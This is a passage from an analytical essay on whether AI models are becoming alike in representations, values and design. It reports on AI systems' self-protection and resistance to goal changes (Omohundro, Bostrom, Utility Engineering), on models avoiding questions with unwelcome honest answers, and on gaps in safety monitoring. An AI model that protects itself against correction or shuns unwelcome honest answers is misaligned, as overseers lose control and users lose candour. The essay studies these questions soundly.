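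Shared data and methods could still explain the similarity. All the text models in the table are Transformers that learned to place texts with similar meanings close together, and Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same objective and modality. The results were much weaker for CLIP, which learned partly from images, although vec2vec was given only its text embeddings. They were also weaker for medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia passages used to train the translator. On those records, models with different bases matched between 1% and 60% of the time. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts for each pair.

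Independent training doesn't always produce such a close match. *DuoJEPA* (2026) separately trained two encoders for satellite data and looked for a rotation that would translate one's representations into the other's. The match was well above chance but far weaker than for two encoders trained together with translation as one of the training objectives.

### Scientific models of matter

Some of the scientific models are stronger evidence for a common optimum because their data, inputs and design all differ. A chemist can describe a small molecule with a line of text or with the position of each atom. Edamadaka and colleagues compared models that read one description with models that read the other. These pairs were more similar than any pair of vision and language models in the 2024 work on the Platonic hypothesis. For proteins, models that read the sequence of building blocks and models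 that read the folded structure were nearly twice as similar as the closest small-molecule pair.

The researchers also tested general-purpose language models, which had learned from internet text and not specifically from chemistry. Given the text descriptions of molecules, these models were about as similar to the models that read atomic positions as the specialized text models were.

The two descriptions are not fully independent, though. The molecules in this test were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the line of text contained most of the information in the atomic positions. This resembles Efros's objection that Wikipedia captions and pictures have similar content by design. A shared optimum is still a reasonable explanation, but it applies to cases where both kinds of model receive nearly the same facts.

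Edamadaka and colleagues also report that models became more similar to the best model as they got better at predicting the energy of materials. The models' shared training data weakens this as evidence that one solution is best. According to the paper's list, 30 of the 34 trained models that read atomic positions had learned from one or more of the same three collections of materials. Those 30 had also learned from energies calculated with the same approximate method, so they may have converged partly on that method's description of matter.

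MACE-OFF, the main exception, was trained on a different dataset, with energies from a different method. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations had little in common with those of other accurate models. The researchers suggest that it found a solution that works only in a narrow area, since one of the other models did better on a broader test. They may be right, but the difference in training would explain the result equally well. And if we assume that every accurate but unusual model has missed the best solution, no result could be evidence against convergence.

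One finding about molecular models does favour a common optimum. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. Some architectures guarantee that a model respects this, while certain versions of Orb V3 learn it through an extra penalty during training. Their representations closely resembled those of the models with the guarantee, and versions without the penalty were much less similar. Similarity depended more on whether models respected this real property of the problem than on their architecture, although the developers knew about the property and deliberately encouraged it.

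### Networks and brains

Brains evolved long before artificial networks and learn in other ways, so they might seem the ideal independent comparison. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. In most, researchers gave people and a model the same story, sentences or film. They then fitted a formula that predicts activity in each part of the brain from the model's internal numbers, and measured how well the predictions matched the scans.

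Larger models often predict brain activity better, which the reviewers take as support for the Platonic hypothesis. But a larger model also gives researchers more numbers to fit to the brain data. When one team compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another team found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. The evidence on wider training is also mixed. One study found that training models to follow instructions improved their match with brain activity by an average of 6%, while another found no significant benefit after accounting for size.

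Language models are also less independent of brains than their construction suggests, because they learn from text that people wrote. A model that imitates human language well enough will probably represent some of the same distinctions that people make, whether or not these are the best way to represent the world. Similarities between language models and brains may therefore come from this training rather than from each finding the same solution separately.

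*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) extends translation without paired examples to people. It found that representations learned from one person's brain scans could be rotated to match another person's, without using information about which scans corresponded. A common origin could explain this shared structure as easily as a single best solution could, because people have similar genes, develop in similar ways and grow up in similar surroundings.

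### How the causes compare

| Cause | Strength of the evidence | Does it need a shared origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | Strong in small controlled experiments and among scientific models; size of the effect unknown for commercial models | Yes |
| Distillation and AI-written training text | Strong that traits can pass from one model to another; little public evidence about how often rivals copy each other | Yes |
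| Similar post-training and preference data | Strong that it often makes individual models more repetitive; weaker that it makes different models alike | Partly: developers need not share data, but their raters must have similar tastes |
| Shared architecture and training methods | Moderate; architecture matters most on unfamiliar inputs | Yes |
| Pressure from the task | Moderate; clear in small experiments and plausible for models of matter, but no test has used fully independent systems | No |

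## Are the values of different models converging too?

Two agents can agree about every fact and still want different things, as an arsonist and a firefighter may both know exactly how a fire will spread through a building. Researchers therefore have to study values directly, mostly by having models choose between options. Different models make largely similar choices, but they differ more when good principles conflict or when the models can act freely.

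### Intelligence and final goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent could use this skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for minor exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

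One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without wanting to act on it. Intelligent agents would then come to share goals, much as they agree on arithmetic. Bostrom points out that David Hume thought beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan brilliantly but lack the faculty that moral understanding requires. Bostrom can accept that some philosophers would call such an agent irrational, because the thesis is only about skill at prediction and planning.

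The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. Even if it is true, future agents might all have similar goals because people built them from similar data. The thesis removes one reason to expect convergence but gives no reason to expect variety.

### Different ends, similar means

Agents with different final goals may still want many of the same things as means to those goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will try to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence and adds better reasoning and better technology to the list. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and one that wants to make paperclips both need energy and computers. Both also have a reason to keep running, since they can't pursue their goals once they are switched off.

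This would be convergence on a common optimum, because the same means are useful for achieving almost any goal. But agents would become alike only in their means. Two agents that both protect their goals will keep whatever different goals they started with, so this similarity would help preserve the variety of goals. It also wouldn't make them allies, since agents that want the same energy for different purposes would compete for it.

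The prediction is less certain for agents that compete with equals. Bostrom's clearest case for unlimited expansion is an agent with no serious rivals. In a world of many powerful agents, a latecomer may find that others already hold all the resources. An agent might even gain by changing its goals. For example, others would be more willing to make deals with it if they could verify that it had come to value promise-keeping for its own sake. Bostrom accepts that such strategic considerations could be important exceptions and that nobody fully understands them.

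*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models from several developers, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, favoured themselves in association tests. This is a small example of likeness in form without likeness in content, since two agents that each favour themselves share a disposition but may have opposing goals. The preference was shallow, though, because it depended on which name the researchers gave the model in its instructions and weakened when they told a model that it was a rival model.

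### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that models' values become more alike as the models become more capable. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the choice.

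They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. Since a model's choices vary, they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

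More capable models chose more consistently. In the largest models, under 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each pair of models' utilities, and found that it rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On a separate list of 150 US policy proposals, most models clustered together, which fits earlier reports that language models lean left.

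Greater consistency could produce some of this convergence by itself. Suppose two models' true preferences have a correlation of 0.8. If half of the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be only 0.4. If a tenth is noise, it will be 0.72. The models would seem to converge even though their true preferences had not become more similar. Some of the choices were also easy. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and almost any system that had learned from human writing would rank those two the same way. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the convergence is pretraining on overlapping data, which would mean the models' similar values have a common origin.

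The results give mixed support to the idea of shared intermediate goals. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed, as Omohundro's argument predicts. But models' preference for non-coercive power did not grow with capability, and larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force. Because these were all choices between imagined futures, they don't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

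### Do the rankings predict behaviour?

Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference when it would otherwise be neutral. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries using rating scales. GPT-4o again valued some countries' people above others when the scale had no neutral point, but it chose the neutral point for every pair when the scale included one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. Such answers made up 48% to 100% of their stated preferences.

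Neither study tested whether values converge. A slight preference that appears only when a model has to choose may be real, and many models may share it, but it is a poor guide to how an agent would behave if it had other options.

A consistent ranking may also have no effect on a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated utilities for seven models, and these predicted further choices with 94% accuracy. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know what had been promised preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly just 51.2% of the time, about the same as chance. When the model was urged to do well, its work won 76.8% of comparisons. The result shows that a ranking need not work as a goal, but not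 that models have no values, since a conscientious translator might work equally hard for any client.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start the tasks they picked, so that their choices had consequences. The models largely agreed about which types of question to answer, with a median correlation of 0.79. They agreed less about professional tasks from nine economic sectors, where correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6 and several pairs of models had almost no preferences in common.

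The contrast was sharper when the models had free time. They wrote 400 essays on subjects they chose, and another model labelled 84% of them "contemplative". When they had web access and a computer, their activities varied. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Models may therefore act less similarly than their writing suggests, although these sessions lasted at most ten turns.

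### When good principles conflict

Two people may both care about honesty and kindness but disagree about what to tell a dying relative. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for disagreements of this kind among language models. They used AI to write more than 300,000 requests that each set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, assuring a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

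Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. On the requests that caused the most disagreement, Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models to efficiency. The companies' models did not clearly differ on some other values, such as business effectiveness.

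These figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult and compared the companies' priorities only on requests that had already produced disagreement. Models from the same company also differed. OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly on more than 26,000 requests, even after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

The results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Models may rank most outcomes similarly and treat both honesty and efficiency as good, but differ over which should take priority when they conflict. Those differences could matter a great deal among future agents, since a powerful agent would face such trade-offs constantly.

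### Moral and legal judgement

Some studies of moral judgement find almost perfect agreement between models. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each option expressed one of ten basic values, such as benevolence, security or power. The researchers counted how often five American and five Chinese models chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, while correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

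This comparison exaggerates the contrast because each person answered only about 110 questions, so chance affected people's profiles much more than the models'. Two models can also have the same profile while making different decisions. If one chooses benevolence on half of the questions and security on the other half, and the other does the reverse, their profiles are identical although they never agree. The average model's profile correlated at 0.99 with the average person's, so the models may be alike because they are all close to the human average.

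*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared the views of 75 model configurations with people's views about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. On the fitted trend, a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to human preferences. Two models that both approach the human average will end up close to each other.

Models can also share judgements that differ from the human average. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which passages models and readers marked in 120 web documents. Agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for those from 2024 to 0.178 for those from 2026, while agreement between two readers was about 0.04. A model that had learned the average reader's view should match a typical reader better than another reader does, but no model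 detectably did so. This is rare evidence of a trend over time, though it concerns judgements about what is important in a text, not about what is right.

Shared leanings also appear in legal judgements. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and about 250 people what amount of each of 25 things is legally reasonable. The table gives the median answers to five of the questions. The spread is the median distance between the answers to a question and their median, in the same units as the answers.

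| Question | People's median | Models' median | People's spread | Models' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 | 0 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again | 50% | 30% | 25 | 10 |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 8 | 60 |

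The models' answers usually varied less than the people's, and on several questions they were more favourable to governments or companies. The models' answers about immigrant detention varied more in absolute terms, but a spread of 60 days around a median of 90 is proportionally no larger than a spread of 8 days around a median of 10.

### How developers choose values

Developers deliberately shape some of a model's values in post-training, and some publish documents that set out how their models should behave. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec that Zhang and colleagues studied has detailed rules and examples of good responses. The constitutions in Anthropic's early work were lists of broader principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others on Apple's terms of service. Anthropic had models criticize and revise their own answers using these principles, then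 trained them further with AI feedback based on the same principles. OpenAI has trained models to reason through written safety rules before answering.

Even detailed documents leave room for interpretation. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users mean well but also restricts dangerous help, and some requests make it hard to follow both rules. Zhang and colleagues had three models from different companies judge whether answers followed the Model Spec. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, an answer gave a parent the science curriculum they wanted, without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that the omission sacrificed accuracy. Two companies could therefore adopt the same document and still produce models with different priorities.

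Developers can also change values a model has already acquired. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations the training had not covered.

### Would future agents share these values?

Models probably agree on broad moral questions partly because they learn from shared human data, so the agreement may not extend to agents that learn in some other way. Commercial and legal pressure probably explains other similarities. Companies that sell to the same public under similar laws have good reason to make their models decline the same requests. All 12 models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused more often when a request involved a risk of child grooming, and Wang and colleagues found a general aversion to obscene and harmful questions. Post-training may also standardize tastes, since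 the most heavily post-trained assistants gave the most conventional one-word answers in Parikh's census. An agent built for an army, or for an owner who doesn't need to please the public, would face different pressures.

Some shared preferences are harder to explain. The models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid tedious work such as sorting words, even though customers often want AI for that work. The more capable models avoided it more. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The researchers had no access to the models before post-training, so they couldn't tell when in training these preferences arose.

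Today's models learned from human writing, so their agreement on values is very weak evidence of a moral truth that motivates everyone who understands it. Such a truth would lead even agents with a different history to share these values. The reasons for gathering resources and protecting one's goals apply to far more kinds of agents, but they don't determine what an agent's final goals are. Competition could still narrow the range of final goals by eliminating agents whose goals put them at a disadvantage, even if no agent ever changed its goals.

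## Will the causes of today's sameness last?

Many causes of today's sameness depend on how companies train and sell models, and some of these practices are changing. Models now learn more from their own attempts at tasks and less from human examples. Alternatives to the Transformer exist, and customers can cheaply adapt models to their own needs. So far, though, these changes have mostly happened at rival companies at about the same time or left the shared base model in place. The cost of training, easy copying and specialized chips may also keep models alike.

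### Learning from experience instead of human text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A computer can often score the attempts, for example by running a program the model has written, so people don't have to write example answers or compare pairs of answers. If models gained most of their abilities this way, overlapping web text and raters' similar tastes would explain less of their behaviour.

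This shift has begun. The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. At roughly that time, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared and leading developers turned more to reinforcement learning. But rival companies took up reinforcement learning at around the same time, so it gave them another technique in common.

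Reinforcement learning also usually starts from a model that has already learned from human text, and it can only reward methods that the model tries. Suppose web text has taught two models to solve a puzzle by one method 90% of the time and by another, equally good method 10% of the time. They will choose the same method 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Since both methods earn the same reward, further training favours neither. In the simplest case, each model eventually drifts by chance to using only one method, with a 90% chance that it is the first. The two models still have an 82% chance of ending up with the same method, so training has preserved a similarity that came from the web. If one method works better, training will push both models towards it, and they will be alike because of a common optimum.

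Reinforcement learning removes the influence of human text only where the reward favours something different. It may do little to change the arbitrary habits that Parikh's census measured. In that census, models gave more conventional one-word answers when they reasoned first. Leading language models still begin with text. A system that learned from the start in a simulated world would inherit much less from human writing, but if competing companies trained such systems in the same simulator, the systems would share a new origin.

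### New architectures and world models

Some models on the market already depart from the standard Transformer. Jamba combines Transformer layers with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far. But its training data still included Common Crawl, a source common to many models. Companies disclose too little about their newest closed models for outsiders to tell how far the industry has moved away from Transformers.

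World models, which predict the results of actions, can also be Transformers. In experiments by Li and colleagues, every predictor was a Transformer, but one was built on a ResNet. It stayed different from the others even when the researchers trained it for several times as long or used another predictor as the reference. Architecture may keep systems different even when they learn the same task, although this predictor also performed poorly. Switching from chatbots to world models would not bring this architectural variety if developers kept using Transformers.

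### National models, custom versions and continued learning

Governments and companies that want their own models could add variety, and researchers in China already use Chinese open-weight models far more than researchers elsewhere do. But new developers may not produce different models, since the five American and five Chinese models that Huang and colleagues tested had nearly identical value profiles. A national model would be more likely to differ if its developer used local data and its own methods from the start than if the developer fine-tuned Qwen or Llama.

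Cheap customization has a similar limit as a source of diversity. A bank and a hospital can make the same base model behave very differently in their own fields, but the two versions may still fail on the same questions if neither customer thought to change how the model answers them. Most new open-weight derivatives already come from a single model family, so customization can increase the number of models without adding new families.

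A system that kept learning after release could change much more. Two identical copies, one working in a shipyard and the other in a court, might have little in common after ten years. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new gets worse at what it could do before. Hooker described this in 2020 as a common problem for deep networks, whereas human brains keep adding skills throughout life. Developers can avoid it by storing notes about each user instead of changing the model's weights, but then the underlying model stays the same for everyone. Even if the copies did learn separately, developers could combine what they learned into the next version, which would undo much of the divergence.

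### Does AI have a dominant design?

Other industries have gone through periods of variety and sameness. William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea of a dominant design in the 1970s from a study of the car industry. When a product is new, nobody knows what the technology can do or what customers want, so companies try many designs. Eventually one design attracts so many buyers that competitors have to copy it or leave the market. Companies then compete more on cost and invest in specialized equipment, which makes changing the design expensive.

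Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, divides this process into three phases. The table compares them with the AI industry.

| | Fluid phase | Transitional phase | Specific phase | AI industry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Diverse, often custom-made | At least one stable design that sells in volume | Mostly standard | Transformers widespread, model families changing |
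| Competitors | Few, with unstable market shares | Many, but falling in number after a dominant design appears | Few, with stable market shares | Number of developers still growing, leaders changing often |
| Equipment | General-purpose | Partly automated | Special-purpose | Increasingly specialized chips |
| Innovation | Frequent major changes to products | Major changes to production | Small, cumulative improvements | Rapid gains in ability |

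AI fits the transitional phase best. If it enters the specific phase, the number of developers should fall, market shares should stabilize, and companies should compete mainly on price.

*Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) contrasts two views of what happens after that. In the original account, a dominant design appears once and lasts as long as the product has customers. In the other, new technologies keep restarting the process. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) supports the second view. It studied the cement, glass and minicomputer industries over periods of up to 92 years and found that a technological breakthrough generally led to a period of competing designs and then to a single standard, at least where patents were not a significant factor.

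Anderson and Tushman count a design as dominant if it makes up more than half of new sales for at least four years. No family of open-weight models has held a majority of new derivatives for that long, since Mistral lost its majority within a year and Qwen's rise began only in 2024. The Transformer has probably passed a similar test among language models. Murmann and Frenken point out that dominance in cars also depends on the level of detail. The internal combustion engine beat steam and electricity in 1902, but the V-8, one version of that engine, became dominant only in the 1930s. The Transformer is like the internal combustion engine, while Llama and Qwen are more like particular versions of it, such as the V-8.

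AI would fit the cycle that Anderson and Tushman describe only if something other than the Transformer brought a clear jump in performance, several rival versions followed, and a new standard then won a lasting majority. If the Transformer instead stays dominant through several large advances in AI, the original account will fit better. A third possibility is that robots, chatbots and scientific models each settle on a different architecture. Murmann and Frenken report a similar pattern in aircraft, which had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and motorcycles, which had one only from 1937 to 1949. Variety then grew as the machines came to serve more purposes.

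A dominant design need not be the best one. Some of the researchers whom Murmann and Frenken review think a design wins because it is the best compromise between users' needs, which would make it a common optimum. Others point to lower costs at large volumes or to the advantages of owning something compatible with what other people own, either of which can turn a small early lead into dominance. Strategy can matter too. JVC's VHS video recorders beat Sony's Betamax, which had reached the market first, largely because JVC licensed its design to many other manufacturers. Anderson and Tushman found that dominant designs lagged behind the best technology in their industries. The Transformer's popularity therefore isn't enough to show that future agents would arrive at it independently.

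### Did the Transformer win a hardware lottery?

The Transformer's early lead might be partly due to computer chips. During training, a Transformer can process a whole passage at once, rather than one word after another as older language networks did. This suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at the same time.

Hooker uses the history of neural networks to show how much this kind of match can matter. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations. Symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules, fitted the programming languages of the time much better. Neural networks became practical only after researchers adopted GPUs, which had been developed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats.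 A year later, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Symbolic AI's earlier dominance was therefore partly due to the available tools, and it ended when those tools changed.

Specialized chips could make today's dominant model design harder to replace. Hooker cites estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that a chip pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design chips for models that already have a market. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for Transformers could similarly hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it word by word.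 Text diffusion would only partly reduce sameness, since many such models also use Transformers.

These examples don't show that the losing ideas were better. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done with different hardware, and capsule networks might have failed on any chip. Researchers could test whether the Transformer won a hardware lottery by comparing it with a rival on several kinds of chip, measuring both the calculations and the time each needs to reach the same quality. Suppose the rival needs half as many calculations, but existing chips run it at 20% of their top speed and a Transformer at 60%. The rival will then take 1.5 times as long. On a chip that ran both at 60%, the rival would take half as long as the Transformer. Such a reversal would be good evidence of a hardware lottery. If the Transformer were faster even on chips designed for its rivals,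 its success would look more like a common optimum.

Researchers have some influence over hardware, too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) encourages them to write algorithms for chips not yet widely available, which would help create a market for those chips. Governments can also pay for alternatives. Hooker mentions a Chinese semiconductor fund of $47 billion and an American programme of $1.5 billion. If countries developed quite different chips, each kind might favour a different type of model. But if they all competed to run Transformers more cheaply, the extra investment would strengthen the existing standard.

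### Cost, copying and shared tests

The rising cost of training makes unfamiliar designs riskier. Hooker reports an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost over $12 million. A company with $5 billion to spend could afford fifty training runs at $100 million each but only five at $1 billion. It would probably hesitate to use one of those five on an untested architecture. Small trial runs reduce this risk, but an idea that works only at large scale could still go unnoticed.

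Successful methods spread by copying, and AI may make copying easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in a test called CORE-Bench, and that fifteen months later they had reached the top of the test's range. CORE-Bench supplies each paper's code and data, so copying a method from a written description would be harder. Still, a published discovery may now reach every competitor sooner.

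If AI companies keep more of their discoveries secret, their methods could become less alike. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." But secrecy does little to prevent distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see its answers.

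Shared tests can make models alike even when developers keep their methods secret. Developers who judge their models by the same coding and mathematics tests will tend to keep whatever changes raise their scores. This pressure won't end just because models master one test, since developers can all move to the next. It would weaken if customers came to value very different things, as buyers of a children's tutor and a mining robot presumably would.

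### AI systems that help build their successors

AI systems now do part of the work of developing new models, which could prolong sameness or end it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how the company did each task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while a person supervises. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) adds that AI was at least a collaborator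 in over 90% of the tasks.

METR also found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to a summary by the science-communication group Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounts for around 80% of the speedup. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. People therefore still make many of the choices that shape a new model, though a shrinking share of them.

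One model could pass its traits to many successors through the training data it writes, as teacher models did in the experiments on subliminal learning. It could also influence them by choosing which experiments to run and judging the results. Anthropic's index already uses Claude both to do the work and to rate it, and the judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured models like themselves. Safety monitoring might not catch an inherited habit such as a narrow taste in research ideas. Anthropic's monitoring system looks for dangerous actions. It flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, according to IT之家, but only about 50 go to a person for review.

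On the other hand, AI could make experiments so cheap that researchers try far more of them. Suppose there are 20 possible research directions and ten human teams each choose one at random. On average, they will cover about eight. If a model chooses instead, and picks one of the same three directions 90% of the time, ten choices will cover only about four directions, but a hundred will cover between ten and eleven. A model that usually picks the same few directions can therefore cover more than people do if it runs enough experiments, although it would cover more if it chose more evenly.

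Exploring more widely can make models more alike. If every company searches all 20 directions and adopts the one with the highest benchmark score, they may all choose the same one, whereas with a narrower search each might have found a different, slightly worse solution. AI researchers could therefore make models converge on a common optimum even without passing on any of their own traits.

It also matters which model each company uses to develop its next one. If each uses its own, the models could form separate lineages, with those in each lineage staying very similar while the lineages grow apart. If most companies use the same model, its habits could spread throughout the industry. Researchers could check for this spread by comparing traits that don't affect performance, such as a favourite animal or the word a model picks when asked for any word. If new models from different companies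 increasingly shared one earlier model's odd preferences, inheritance would be the likely cause. A common optimum would be the more likely explanation if the models became alike only in ways that improved their work.

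## Does today's evidence bear on long-run competition among agents?

Theories of long-run competition mostly predict that agents will become alike in whatever affects how fast they grow or spread. They leave much else open, often including what the agents ultimately want. The selection they describe also differs greatly from what happens in today's AI industry, so the similarity of present models is weak evidence for or against them.

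### Traits that do not pay

In his 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom imagines a world of uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. Some uploads start to buy modules for particular abilities, such as doing arithmetic or putting thoughts into words. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, which creates pressure to standardize. The result could be a rich and complicated economy with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious, but humour, love and art disappear because they take time away from work.

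Both scenarios assume that the things we value put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. Art and play might survive as signals, much as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, partly because advanced agents could have an auditor inspect them directly. He argues only that we have no good reason to assume that evolution will keep going well, not that either scenario will happen.

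A type of agent can lose this competition without dying out. Suppose two types each own half the world's wealth, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2% because it spends more on enjoying life. After 500 years the slower type will be about 20,000 times richer than it was, but it will own less than 1% of the total. Bostrom counts even this as a disaster, since the faster type will have used up resources that could have supported better lives.

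In these scenarios, agents become alike in lacking anything unprofitable, though their designs could still vary a great deal. Bostrom suggests there might be room for single modules, vast colonies of them, and minds as complex as ours but built quite differently.

### Digital workers with few ancestors

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) considers a world of "ems", brain emulations that anyone with the hardware can copy. Once developers have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks, competition pushes almost all wages down to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Most wages then go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality* quotes Hanson's smaller estimate that most ems will descend from "a few hundred humans".

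Hanson expects these workers to be smart and conscientious, and perhaps to work twelve hours a day. Competition favours those traits because they are profitable. But Hanson also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so ems would inherit human desires that no longer serve any purpose. If one of the best programmers loved sailing, millions of copies might love it too. Competition would have selected the original for programming skill, and the love of sailing would have spread only because it was copied along with that skill.

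### The race to colonize space

Hanson's most exact prediction of uniformity concerns settlers spreading between the stars. In the model that Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, sets out, a "seed" lands near a star, builds up a colony and later launches more seeds. At the front of the expansion, the winning strategy is the one with the highest value of

x ÷ T, provided that N ÷ A is at least 1

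where x is the distance covered in each generation, T is the time a generation takes, N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. The condition means that each colony must, on average, replace itself.

Suppose one group of settlers builds for 100 years and then sends seeds 10 light years at half the speed of light, so each generation takes 120 years. Another group builds for 150 years and sends seeds 20 light years at the same speed, so each generation takes 190 years. If both groups replace themselves, the second will be about 22,000 light years ahead after a million years. Only settlers who use a strategy very close to the fastest will remain at the front. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, concludes that these settlers will all build similar colonies, launch similar seeds and spend little on luxuries.

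This argument needs enough variation among the settlers, enough generations, and enough resemblance between one generation and the next. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that no central power can control the frontier. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that all these assumptions together apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. *Space races*, a study of very fast expansion, points out that if settlers make long journeys instead of short hops, there will be few generations for competition to act on, and the settlers may adopt different strategies.

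Even at the frontier, settlers would be alike mainly in how they spread. Hanson finds it hard to say what their minds, languages or art would be like. Settlers with different motives could also behave in the same way. One might be determined to win the race, while another might simply have inherited an urge to launch seeds after 150 years.

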